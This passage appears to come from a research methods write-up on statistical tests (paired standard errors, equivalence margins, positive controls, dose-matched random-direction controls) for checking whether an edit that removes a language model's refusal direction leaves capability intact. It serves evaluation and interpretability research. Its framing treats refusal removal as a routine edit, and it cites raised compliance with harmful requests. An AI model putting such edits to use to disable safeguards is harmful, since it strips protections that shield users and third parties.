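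Items on which the models agree don't affect the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out those that are unlikely to change. They ran the smaller Llama 10 times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 of the 12,032 items had the same outcome every time. With these removed, the comparison with 8-bit attention still included 1,662 of its 1,864 discordant items. The shortcut is riskier for an edit meant to remove refusal, because it assumes that the edit affects the same items as random noise. If the edit erased the facts behind answers that the original model always got right, the test would miss the damage because those items had been left out.

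### Related items and repeated answers

The paired standard error and McNemar's test both assume the items are independent. Many suites violate this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. Suppose the 200 items in the example are really 100 questions in two wordings each, and both wordings always have the same outcome. The accuracies stay at 77% and 74%, but there are now only seven independent losses and four independent gains. The standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.3 points and the p-value from 0.29 to 0.55.

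Real clusters are rarely so uniform. A clustered standard error accounts for whatever correlation exists within the clusters. The evaluator subtracts the net difference from each item's d, adds up the results within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. To get the standard error, the evaluator adds these squares, takes the square root, and divides by n. If every item is its own cluster, this reduces to the ordinary paired formula.

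Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on a third benchmark. These ratios are for the accuracy of a single model. They may well be smaller for the difference between an edited model and its original, because items in a cluster are often similarly difficult, and pairing removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty.

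Clustering can still change the conclusion of a paired comparison. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro was large enough to reliably detect gaps of the size found between neighbouring models in a top 10. It was too small for four of the nine gaps if all items were treated as independent, and for six if the 14 subjects were treated as clusters. The clustering correction is needed if the researcher wants to generalise to subjects outside the benchmark, but not for a claim about these 14 subjects alone.

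The same problem arises when a researcher pools several models. Three edited models that each answer 200 items do not provide 600 independent comparisons, because an unusual item may affect all three. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) had 80 paired results from three models but only 40 distinct items, so its main test swapped the labels for all of an item's results together.

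Answers vary as well as items. A model that picks its tokens with some randomness may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Asking each model every question K times and averaging the scores reduces the first kind:

variance of the net difference = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n.

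Here ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of a single answer from each model. With 198 items and the values from one of Miller's hypothetical examples, sampling ten answers per item instead of one lowers the standard error from 4.7 to 2.7 points. Repeated sampling should help more when comparing a mildly edited model with the original, because their true success rates on each item will be close. This makes ω² small, so most of the noise comes from variation between answers to the same item, which repeated sampling reduces.

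Ten answers to each of 200 items do not amount to 2,000 independent items. A simple way to account for this is a bootstrap that resamples whole items. A program draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' answers to each item together. It then recalculates the net difference and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the items come in clusters, the program draws whole clusters instead.

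Some evaluators instead set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "true", at zero it always answers "true", so a partial success becomes a complete success or failure. In his example of a true-or-false test, this triples the variance between items. Setting the temperature to zero also tests the model at a setting that users may not choose. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, he recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score, which removes the noise without changing the temperature.

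### Comparing the original with itself

A repeat-run null compares two runs of the original model on the same items with the same settings. The true difference is zero, so any net difference comes from chance or a fault in the procedure. The churn, which is how often the two runs disagree on an item, is the amount of disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

Even at zero temperature, this churn is rarely zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, which occasionally changes the token the model picks. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice, 331 items changed, all but three of them in a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Changing the hardware or software raised the churn to between 2.4% and 2.8%. A churn of 2% between an edited model and its original might therefore be no more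 than a change of hardware or software would cause without any edit.

Many more items change outcome between runs when answers are sampled. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard problems with checkable answers. Two runs of the unmodified model had the same outcome on only 31 of the 40. On the 27 mathematics problems in the set, one run solved 19 and the other 15, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the lower score had come from a single run of an edited model, a tester could easily have reported serious damage.

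Kaplan's full design, published in September, used 220 prompts covering prose in English and Chinese, programming, arithmetic and the hard problems. An automatic judge rated each response from 1 to 7 with its arm hidden. The unmodified model answered each prompt twice, and the second set of ratings differed from the first by −0.05 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A consistent bias in the judge affects both runs equally, so it cannot produce a difference here. Most of the noise came from the model. The standard deviation was 0.94 points between two answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.26 between repeated ratings of the same text.

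The two runs also provide a better baseline. With only one run, an unusually poor answer from the original model makes every other arm look good on that prompt, so Kaplan compared each modified version with the average of the two runs.

A procedure that always gave zero would pass this null test, so Kaplan included models with known damage as positive controls. Two versions that skipped many of the model's layers had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work, and they lost 1.07 and 1.67 points here. The procedure can therefore detect damage, although the size of the loss depended on the prompts and settings.

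Running the original twice does not test the code that applies or runs a modification, so Kaplan tested that code with a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. During development, this test exposed two faults that would have looked like changes in quality. The faster method differed from the baseline by +0.05 points on Qwen but by −0.14 on a Llama model (interval −0.27 to −0.01), and Kaplan could not find the cause. The equivalent check for an edited model would be to pass the original's unaltered weights through the same saving, loading and serving steps.

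In October, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) extended the method to changes in behaviour after further training, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs. These changes are not a measure of capability, but the paper's check on the statistics also applies to capability comparisons. Each of 40 arms answered 180 questions twice. The difference between an arm's two runs averaged 0.6 percentage points, though in a typical arm it was about 3. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 arms, the 5% expected by chance if the intervals are correct.

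Those intervals came from resampling whole questions, because the 180 items were 30 questions in six wordings each. Correlation between wordings of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. Two runs on a single server cannot reveal this variation, so an evaluator should run the original and edited models side by side on the same server.

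## Setting a margin and counting the items it takes

A non-significant difference between an edited model and its original doesn't show that capability is intact, though researchers often conclude that it does. Suppose both models answer 100 items, and the edited model misses six that the original got right and gets right five that the original missed. The net difference is −1 point and the exact McNemar p-value is 1.0, so the test provides no evidence of a difference. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.5 to +5.5 points, so the edit may have lowered accuracy by seven points.

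A smaller suite is more likely to miss a real difference. If an edit lowers the true score by three points and churn is 11%, as in the 200-item example above, a suite of 100 items will give a significant result less than one time in six, while a suite of 2,000 will do so about 98% of the time. A researcher who hopes to report no damage therefore has a reason to test fewer items. An equivalence test removes that incentive because its null hypothesis is that the edit changed capability by at least the margin, and the researcher needs enough data to reject it.

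### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, a procedure that *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* attributes to Schuirmann and Westlake. The first test tries to reject the hypothesis that the edited model is worse by the margin or more, and the second tries to reject the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can call the models equivalent within that margin. With D for the net difference, m for the margin and SE for the paired standard error, the two conditions are

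(D + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − D) / SE > 1.645.

Suppose the original and edited models are tested on the same 2,400 items. The edited model gets 140 items wrong that the original got right, and 124 right that the original got wrong, so churn is 11%. The difference in accuracy, D, is −0.67 points, and its standard error, SE, is 0.68 points. With a margin of two points in either direction, D is 1.97 standard errors above the lower limit and 3.94 below the upper limit, so the edited model passes.

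Equivalently, the whole 90% interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, must lie inside the margin. Here it runs from −1.78 to +0.45, which is inside ±2 but not ±1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the margin. The true difference can't be beyond both ends at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

No amount of data can show that two models are exactly equal. The paper *Trials to assess equivalence* makes the same point about medical treatments. A trial can only show that the true difference between them is unlikely to lie outside a stated range. Any claim that capability is intact should therefore include a number, as in "intact within two points".

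A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to test whether models do equally well in the two languages. All 12 models in that analysis passed. On a subset of 900 paired items per model, McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of the models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points.

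### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests, which checks that the edited model's score has not fallen by the margin or more. A model can pass it however much its score has risen.

Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, reports a case where the non-inferiority and equivalence tests disagree. On 542 programming tasks, a compressed model with three billion parameters solved 366, and a more heavily compressed one with seven billion solved 363. These totals include 48 tasks that only the smaller model solved and 45 that only the larger one solved. The 90% interval for the smaller model's advantage ran from −2.40 to +3.51 percentage points. With a margin of three points, the smaller model passes the non-inferiority test because the interval stays above −3, but the two models fail the equivalence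 test because the interval extends past +3.

This suite had almost no chance of showing equivalence. The interval is 5.9 points wide, and the equivalence range, from −3 to +3, is 6 points wide. If the two models had been exactly equal, the interval would have fitted inside that range about 3% of the time, while the non-inferiority test would have passed about half the time.

Someone using an edited model to look for dangerous capabilities mainly needs to know that it isn't weaker than the original, so a non-inferiority test may be enough. A claim that the edit changed nothing except refusal needs an equivalence test, since a large gain is also a change. The researcher has to choose between the tests before seeing the results.

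### Choosing the margin

The margin should be smaller than the smallest loss that would change someone's decision. In SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss, the average lead over a competing model was about 3 to 5 points, so a five-point margin could hide a loss as large as the whole lead.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand a task to an external tool, tested equivalence within five points. Five points was also the threshold for one of the effects it was trying to rule out, so the test could pass even if that effect was present. The test also used only the averages of three runs. The study had results for 5,000 items but had not linked them between conditions, so it couldn't use the stronger paired test.

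*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of three points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. The first reason works poorly for items scored right or wrong, because at 77% accuracy a single item's score has a standard deviation of 42 points, and 0.2 standard deviations would allow a loss of more than eight points.

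*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points because the groups of models to be distinguished were 30 to 48 points apart. This is a better kind of reason because it depends on the purpose of the comparison, but a five-point margin would be too generous for most claims about edits.

Guessing makes a margin looser than it looks. On four-option questions, a three-point fall in accuracy corresponds to losing about 4% of the answers.

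Patodiya discloses that he chose the three-point margin after seeing the data. He justified it as less than the smallest gain from moving up to the larger model at matched compression, which was 5.2 points. He reports that the main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This range is narrow, so the choice mattered, and a margin declared in advance would have been more convincing.

A researcher who has declared a margin can still report the smallest margin at which the test would have passed, which is 1.78 points in the 2,400-item example. Readers with stricter or looser requirements can then draw their own conclusions.

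### Counting the items

The number of items depends on the margin and the churn. If the true net difference is zero, the paired standard error is √(churn/n). A one-sided test passes when the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. For this to happen 80% of the time, the limit has to be a further 0.842 standard errors away, because a normally distributed error stays below that value 80% of the time. Setting the margin equal to 2.487 standard errors gives

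n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin².

When the true difference is zero, this formula gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test (80% power) and a 60% chance of passing an equivalence test, which requires passing two tests. Of the possible results, 20% are too low to pass the first test and another 20% are too high to pass the second, which leaves 60% that pass both. Singh uses this formula and describes it as giving 80% power for equivalence, but 80% is the chance of passing only one of the two tests.

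To pass both tests 80% of the time, each can fail only 10% of the time, so 1.282 has to replace 0.842 in the formula. *Some theory on equivalence trials* derives this form. Textbook formulas vary, and Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* uses 0.842. The table gives the number of items under each value for a churn of 11%.

| Margin | Items for 80% power, non-inferiority (60% for equivalence) | Items for 80% power, equivalence |
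|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 6,801 | 9,421 |
| ±2 points | 1,701 | 2,356 |
| ±3 points | 756 | 1,047 |
| ±5 points | 273 | 377 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, because the formula divides by its square.

Detecting a difference takes about as many items as ruling one out. In an example with a variance close to that of 11% churn, Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Showing equivalence within three points at the same variance would take about 1,060. Singh's statement that detection needs more items than equivalence is true only with the smaller value in the formula.

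These counts assume that the edit did no harm. If it truly lowers the score by one point and the margin is two, the results centre on −1, one point from the limit. The formula then divides by the square of the margin minus the true loss. Almost all failures now come from one side, so 0.842 is the right value again. With a margin of two points and 11% churn, 80% power takes about 3,000 items if the true loss is half a point, 6,800 if it is one point and 27,200 if it is one and a half. If the true loss equals the margin, adding items will not help, because the test is designed to pass only 5% of the time in that case.

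A claim about several abilities also needs more items. Suppose a researcher will call the edited model intact only if it passes all five benchmarks in a set. Each test can keep the same significance level, because a real loss on any one benchmark is enough to make the whole claim fail. But if the model has an 80% chance of passing each benchmark and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,700 items per benchmark with a margin of ±2 points, instead of 2,356.

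The formula also assumes that items are independent. If every question appears in two wordings that always have the same outcome, the suite needs twice as many items. For tasks with partial credit, the variance of the score differences replaces churn in the formula.

### Churn in compressed models

The churn can't be known before running both models, but Singh's August 2026 audit of compressed models suggests how large it may be. The audit used public item-by-item results for compressed models and their originals, covering 1,707 pairings of a model with a task. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points, ignoring sign. In 145 pairings the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models still got different items right. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right,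 and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

Most of these evaluations were too small to show either equivalence within a margin of two points or a significant difference. Singh divides them into 1,398 pairings from older models that volunteers compressed and 309 from one company's newer releases. In the older group, 4.9% passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% did neither. In the newer group, 78% did neither.

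The next table shows the churn Singh found on three benchmarks and the number of items each needs for a margin of ±2 points. The last column gives that number recalculated for 80% power in both tests together.

| Benchmark | Median churn (middle half of pairings) | Singh's requirement | For 80% power, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% (9.3–25.9%) | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% (4.0–19.8%) | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
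| GPQA | 4.8% (3.5–6.7%) | 749 | about 1,040 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU for these models, but it needs only about a third as many items because the models' answers to it change less. The correction matters for GSM8K, whose test set of 1,319 problems is large enough by Singh's count but too small for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

These churn figures all come from compression, which alters numbers throughout a model. An edit that removes one direction may change fewer answers, or it may change more if it affects how the model reasons or writes. Even among compressed models, median churn was 13.7% in the older group and 4.8% in the newer one. Anyone evaluating a refusal edit should therefore measure churn in a pilot, on items that won't appear in the main suite.

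If 33 of 300 pilot items are discordant, the estimated churn is 11%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 15%. Planning for 15% raises the number of items needed for a ±2-point margin from 2,356 to about 3,200. It's best to look only at the total number of discordant items in the pilot, because knowing which model did better could influence the choice of margin.

### What a report should contain

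Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None had a margin stated in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered. Sample size was less of a problem, since ten of the eleven claims with enough detail to check were based on enough items for a two-point margin.

Singh used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. Singh later withdrew this analysis because the sources had measured those differences rather than setting them in advance as tolerances.

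The audit ends with a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. Give the number of items used and the number the margin requires.
5. Release the results for each item.

Singh argues that the standard suits any two models similar enough to be worth comparing, which includes an edited model and its original. The fifth line lets readers check the others, because anyone with the item results can rerun the test at a different margin. For a refusal edit, the released file should also show which responses were refusals and which the scoring program could not parse.

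### What tiny suites cannot show

Some suites have only 20 or 50 items, often because experts have to write or mark them. In a suite of 20, each item is worth five points, so the score cannot change by just one or two. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant items, all in the same direction, to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05 (2/64, or 0.031), so the smallest drop it can detect in this suite is 30 points. If an edit truly breaks 10% of the answers and repairs none, the chance of seeing six or more losses is about 1%.

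Seeing no losses in a test does not prove that capability is intact. Let q be the true share of items that the original model gets right and the edited model gets wrong. The chance of seeing no losses in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Items, with no losses | 95% upper bound on the loss rate (one-sided) |
|---|---|
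| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A perfect result on 20 items is therefore compatible with an edit that breaks one answer in eight. The same bound applies to the net loss, which can't exceed the loss rate. Getting the bound below 2% requires 149 items with no losses, and seeing no losses in that many items is unlikely if churn is anywhere near the levels in compressed models.

When there are no discordant items, the paired standard error is zero and the 90% interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The equivalence test would then pass at any margin, however small the suite, so the paired standard error can't be used in this case.

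Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied this problem by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, which is the basis for the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. In each experiment, the researchers drew 100 sets of true values for the models' performance and, for each set, simulated 200 suites at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

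CLT and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. For a single model on 100 independent questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller suites. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well. The Wilson interval uses the expected error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when a model gets everything right. A Bayesian interval starts with a probability distribution over possible accuracies and updates it with the results. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true accuracy often enough but was wider than necessary.

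The Wilson interval applies to a single proportion, such as one model's accuracy. For two models that answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its stated coverage on small suites. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

That recommendation needs some care for edited models. The main simulations drew their true values from the same distributions that the Bayesian methods assume, which favours those methods. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the CLT ones. However, the paired simulation assumes an average correlation of only one third between the two models. An edited model usually correlates much more strongly with its original, so the recommended interval may be wider than necessary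 on a tiny suite.

Miller considers CLT intervals sufficient for suites with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for suites with thousands. They disagree mostly about suites with fewer than a few hundred questions. A better interval measures the uncertainty on such a suite more accurately, but 20 items are still too few for a margin of two points.

### Positive controls

A damaged edited model can pass an equivalence test on thousands of items if the items are so easy, or the marking so lenient, that the damage doesn't change the score. To check for this, the evaluator can run models with known damage, such as Kaplan's, through the same suite as a positive control.

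The damage to the control model should be about the size of the margin. Almost any suite would reveal a loss of 20 points, so detecting one doesn't show that the suite can detect a loss of two. With 2,356 items and 11% churn, a model that has truly lost two points should show a significant loss about 83% of the time and pass the equivalence test at ±2 only 5% of the time. The evaluator should check that the control shows a significant loss, not just that it fails the equivalence test, because any model would probably fail that test on a suite that was too small.

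*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes something close to a positive control. With 635 items and a margin of five points, a system built on one model passed as equivalent to a stronger reference model, while the best system built on an older model would have needed a margin of 12 points. The older system's failure shows that the scoring can tell a weaker system from a stronger one, at least when the gap is large compared with the margin. The paper also treats this result as evidence that the pass was not due to low power, but low power could not have produced the pass, because it makes an equivalence test fail.

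*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compared ways of routing text among the parts of a language model, included a control whose effect was closer in size to the margin. The main margin was 0.03 in loss, a measure of prediction error. The control, a design known to behave differently, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the other designs, with a 90% interval from −0.041 to −0.025, so it correctly failed the test. It would have passed at 0.05, the widest of the study's three margins. A control with an effect close to the margin can therefore also show that a margin is too wide.

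For a refusal edit, the control could be the original model after compression or with random noise added to its weights. The evaluator first has to measure the control's loss on a large separate suite, because it would be circular to use the same suite to establish the damage and to detect it. The loss may not carry over exactly, since both of Kaplan's damaged models lost more in the later test than in earlier work. Using two controls, one with slightly less damage than the margin and one with slightly more, allows for some of this difference.

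Each ability needs its own control, since detecting damaged arithmetic doesn't establish that the suite would detect lost knowledge. An easier check is to take the original model's stored results and change a random 2% of the items from right to wrong. This tests the statistical code, but not whether easy items or lenient marking would hide real damage, because no damaged model has answered the items.

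## Random-direction controls

Even when a suite reliably detects a two-point loss, the evaluator needs a random-direction control to tell whether the choice of direction caused it. To draw a random direction, a program picks an independent, normally distributed number for each dimension and divides the resulting vector by its length. This makes the draw isotropic, so every direction is equally likely.

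### Three comparisons

Comparing the accuracy of the original model, the edited model and a random-direction control gives three differences. Edited minus original is the total change in capability. Random minus original is the change from applying the same operation to an arbitrary direction. Edited minus random is the part of the total change that depends on the choice of direction. The figures below are made up, in percentage points, and assume a test suite large enough to measure all three differences reliably.

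| Edited minus original | Random minus original | Edited minus random | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | The loss comes from the chosen direction, if the doses match |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | The edit did harm, but so would a typical edit of this strength |
| 0 | −3 | +3 | The model relies less on the chosen direction than on a typical one |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both edits are harmless, or the suite cannot detect the harm |

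"No worse than random" describes both the second row and the last, but in the second row the edited model has still lost three points, whatever the cause. A claim that capability is intact therefore requires the equivalence test against the original, which no random-arm result can replace. The last row also needs a positive control.

The evaluator has to compare the edited model directly with the random control, item by item, rather than compare the results of their separate significance tests. Suppose the edited model loses 1.5 points and the random control loses 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.68. The first loss is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.19), but they differ by only 0.6 points. If the two edits change the answers to unrelated items, the standard error of that difference is 0.96, so the difference is too small to show that the refusal direction is special.

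Random-direction controls also apply to refusal itself. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing random directions left refusal unchanged in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.45 in the smallest, 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Researchers often run random-direction controls for the behaviour they want to change but not for capability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added vectors to the activations of four models to shift behaviours such as flattery. Over 109 settings, these vectors raised the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. In a separate test of 56 settings, accuracy on 64 GSM8K problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, but this test did not include random vectors. The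 loss may come more from the strength of the intervention than from its direction, because the models' error in predicting Wikipedia text rose with that strength (rank correlation 0.82).

### Why equal rank does not give equal dose

The obvious control for an edit that removes one direction is to remove one random direction. This matches the rank of the edit, but usually not how much it changes the activations. An activation's squared length is the sum of its squared components along d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of dimensions. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average it carries 1/d of the squared length. With 5,120 dimensions, that is about 0.02%, so removing a random direction typically changes an activation by about 1.4% of its length (1/√5,120).

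Activations have a larger component along a direction the model uses than along a random one. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between an activation and a random direction is typically 0.016, whereas Epifantsev and colleagues found cosines of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction on open-ended questions the model usually refused. Removing the refusal direction would therefore move those activations about seven times as far as removing a random one. On ordinary harmless questions, which make up most capability suites, the cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.03, so removing it would move the activations about twice as far. If removing a random direction doesn't reduce accuracy, that may be because it changes the activations less.

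*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between its random directions and the direction under study, and treats them as a suitable control for that reason. Near-perpendicularity ensures that the random directions contain almost none of the direction under study. But they are also nearly perpendicular to any other fixed direction, including those the model needs for its work, so removing them is likely to be harmless.

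Nadaf acknowledges this limit in the control used in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), a study of why training a model on bad advice on a narrow topic can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf identified a subspace of up to four directions and removed it from the activations throughout such training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

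Nadaf points out that the control matched the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the activations removed. The random subspace would carry less than 0.1% of the activations' squared length, much less than the real one. The comparison therefore does not show whether an effect comes from removing this direction in particular or from removing any direction the model measurably uses. A control matched on usage would separate the two explanations, but Nadaf did not run one. The study also drew only one random subspace and reused it for all three training seeds.

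The refusal edit could also be weaker than a random edit, if the component it removes varies little between inputs and has a small constant part. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that OLMo-3's refusal direction was among the lowest tenth of directions by variance. Such a direction could still have a large constant part, which the edit would also remove. It is therefore better to measure the dose of each edit than to assume that the refusal edit is larger.

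### Ways to match the dose

| Quantity matched | How to match it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rank | Remove the same number of random directions | Share of the activation removed, effect on output |
| Vector length | Add a random vector of the same length | Effect on output |
| Activation covariance | Draw directions with the variances and correlations of real activations | Share removed by a particular draw, effect on output |
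| Share of activation removed | Choose or scale random edits until they remove the same share of squared length | Effect on output |
| Divergence on neutral text | Scale random edits until they change next-token probabilities equally | Disruption of tasks unlike the neutral text |

Matching vector length makes sense when the edit adds a vector to the activations. For an edit that removes a direction it achieves nothing, because every direction has length one by definition. Even with added vectors, equal length does not give equal divergence, as a formula from Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, makes clear. For a small change,

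divergence ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv.

Here c is the length of the added vector and v is its direction. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to small shifts in the activation, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. Matching the vectors' lengths fixes c, but the sensitivity can still differ. If the model is nine times as sensitive along the refusal direction as along a random one, the refusal vector produces nine times the divergence of a random vector of equal length. The random vector would have to be three times as long to produce the same divergence, because divergence grows with the square of length.

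In a second experiment, Nadaf added either a vector from the persona subspace or a random vector of equal length to a model with no extra training. When the vectors were half as long as a typical activation, 4.7% of responses stayed coherent with the persona vector, compared with 86.9% with the random one.

The same data allow a rough comparison of vectors with different lengths. At 0.3 of a typical activation's length, the real vector left 98.1% of responses coherent and made 45.4% misaligned. At 0.5, the random vector reduced coherence more but made only 1.6% misaligned, so it probably didn't fail to produce misalignment just because it was too weak. An evaluator can run a similar check for capability by testing random edits at several strengths.

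Covariance-matched directions are random directions meant to resemble the ones a model uses. Each is the difference between two random vectors generated with the same variances and correlations as real activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that shifting the small GPT-2 model's activations along covariance-matched directions changed its predictions more than shifting them the same distance along isotropic ones.

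The choice of control changed an earlier conclusion about sparse autoencoders, tools that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. Researchers had found that the autoencoders' errors altered GPT-2's predictions far more than isotropic changes of the same size, and had called this pathological. When Lee and Heimersheim used covariance-matched directions instead, the errors no longer looked abnormally harmful, though the comparison varied between layers. They also found a fault in an earlier covariance-based control, which pointed from the current activation towards a random one. Moving in that direction partly subtracts the current activation, which made the control too disruptive.

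Matching covariance brings the average effect closer but does not match the effect of each direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the 15 directions of highest variance with the 15 of highest curvature, which are the directions where a small shift affects the model most. The two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would. High variance is therefore a poor guide to which directions are sensitive.

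Covariance-matched directions can also overlap with the direction under test. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson gives an expected chance cosine of 0.012 between isotropic directions, while 5% of covariance-matched cosines exceeded 0.070. At the token just before the reply begins, where the activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, 5% exceeded 0.41. Ablating a control direction with a cosine of 0.41 to the refusal direction would also remove part of the refusal direction, so a report should give the cosine for every draw.

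Matching the share of the activation removed conflicts with matching the rank, the number of directions removed. Given the Llama cosines above, an evaluator would need to remove about four random directions to match the refusal direction's share on harmless questions, and more than 50 to match it on questions the model usually refuses. Because no single control fits both kinds of text, for a capability claim it makes sense to match the share on text that resembles the capability suite but has no items in common with it.

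Matching divergence on neutral text comes closest to giving a random edit the same effect on the output as the real one. Raj adjusted the strength of each random vector until its divergence on 48 prompts unrelated to the target behaviour was within 10% of the real vector's, and succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also matches divergence, because a random direction of equal length disrupts later computation less and is therefore too weak a control. Luo and colleagues set every strength using only the neutral prompts, which prevents a researcher from tuning the control towards the desired answer after seeing the test scores.

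*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that matching edits by their divergence on neutral sentences does not guarantee that they disrupt a particular task equally. For a refusal edit, the neutral prompts must also be ones that the original model answers. Otherwise, the lost refusals will add to the divergence, and the evaluator will make the random edit too strong. Removing a direction also subtracts its whole component, so there is no strength to adjust. To reach the same divergence, a random edit may have to subtract several times its component, which is not quite the same operation as removing it.

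Matching divergence can also hide the effect of interest. If the refusal direction matters to capability because the model's output is especially sensitive to it, strengthening the random edit until the outputs change equally will remove much of the difference. Running both a same-rank control and a divergence-matched control is safest. If the refusal edit lowers the capability score by three points, the same-rank control by none and the divergence-matched control by three, then removing the refusal direction does more harm than removing a typical direction in the same way, but no more than other edits that change the output as much.

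A matched random edit can also change a model's behaviour. In one test by Luo and colleagues, random isotropic directions at matched divergence had, on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect on behaviour.

### How many random directions

Random directions differ in how much harm they do, so the evaluator needs several of them to know what is normal. If m is the number of random directions and b is the number that lose at least as much accuracy as the real edit, the Monte Carlo p-value is

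p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

If the refusal direction were just another random direction, its loss would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all m + 1 losses. The chance that it would be among the b + 1 largest would therefore be (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) set out this reasoning for simulated data in general in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

Many researchers use b/m instead, which gives an impossible p-value of zero when no random direction does as much harm as the real edit. It also produces too many false alarms. With 20 draws, b/m is at most 0.05 whenever no more than one random direction does at least as much harm as the real edit, and this happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%.

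The correct formula has a floor, which it reaches when b is zero.

| Random directions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

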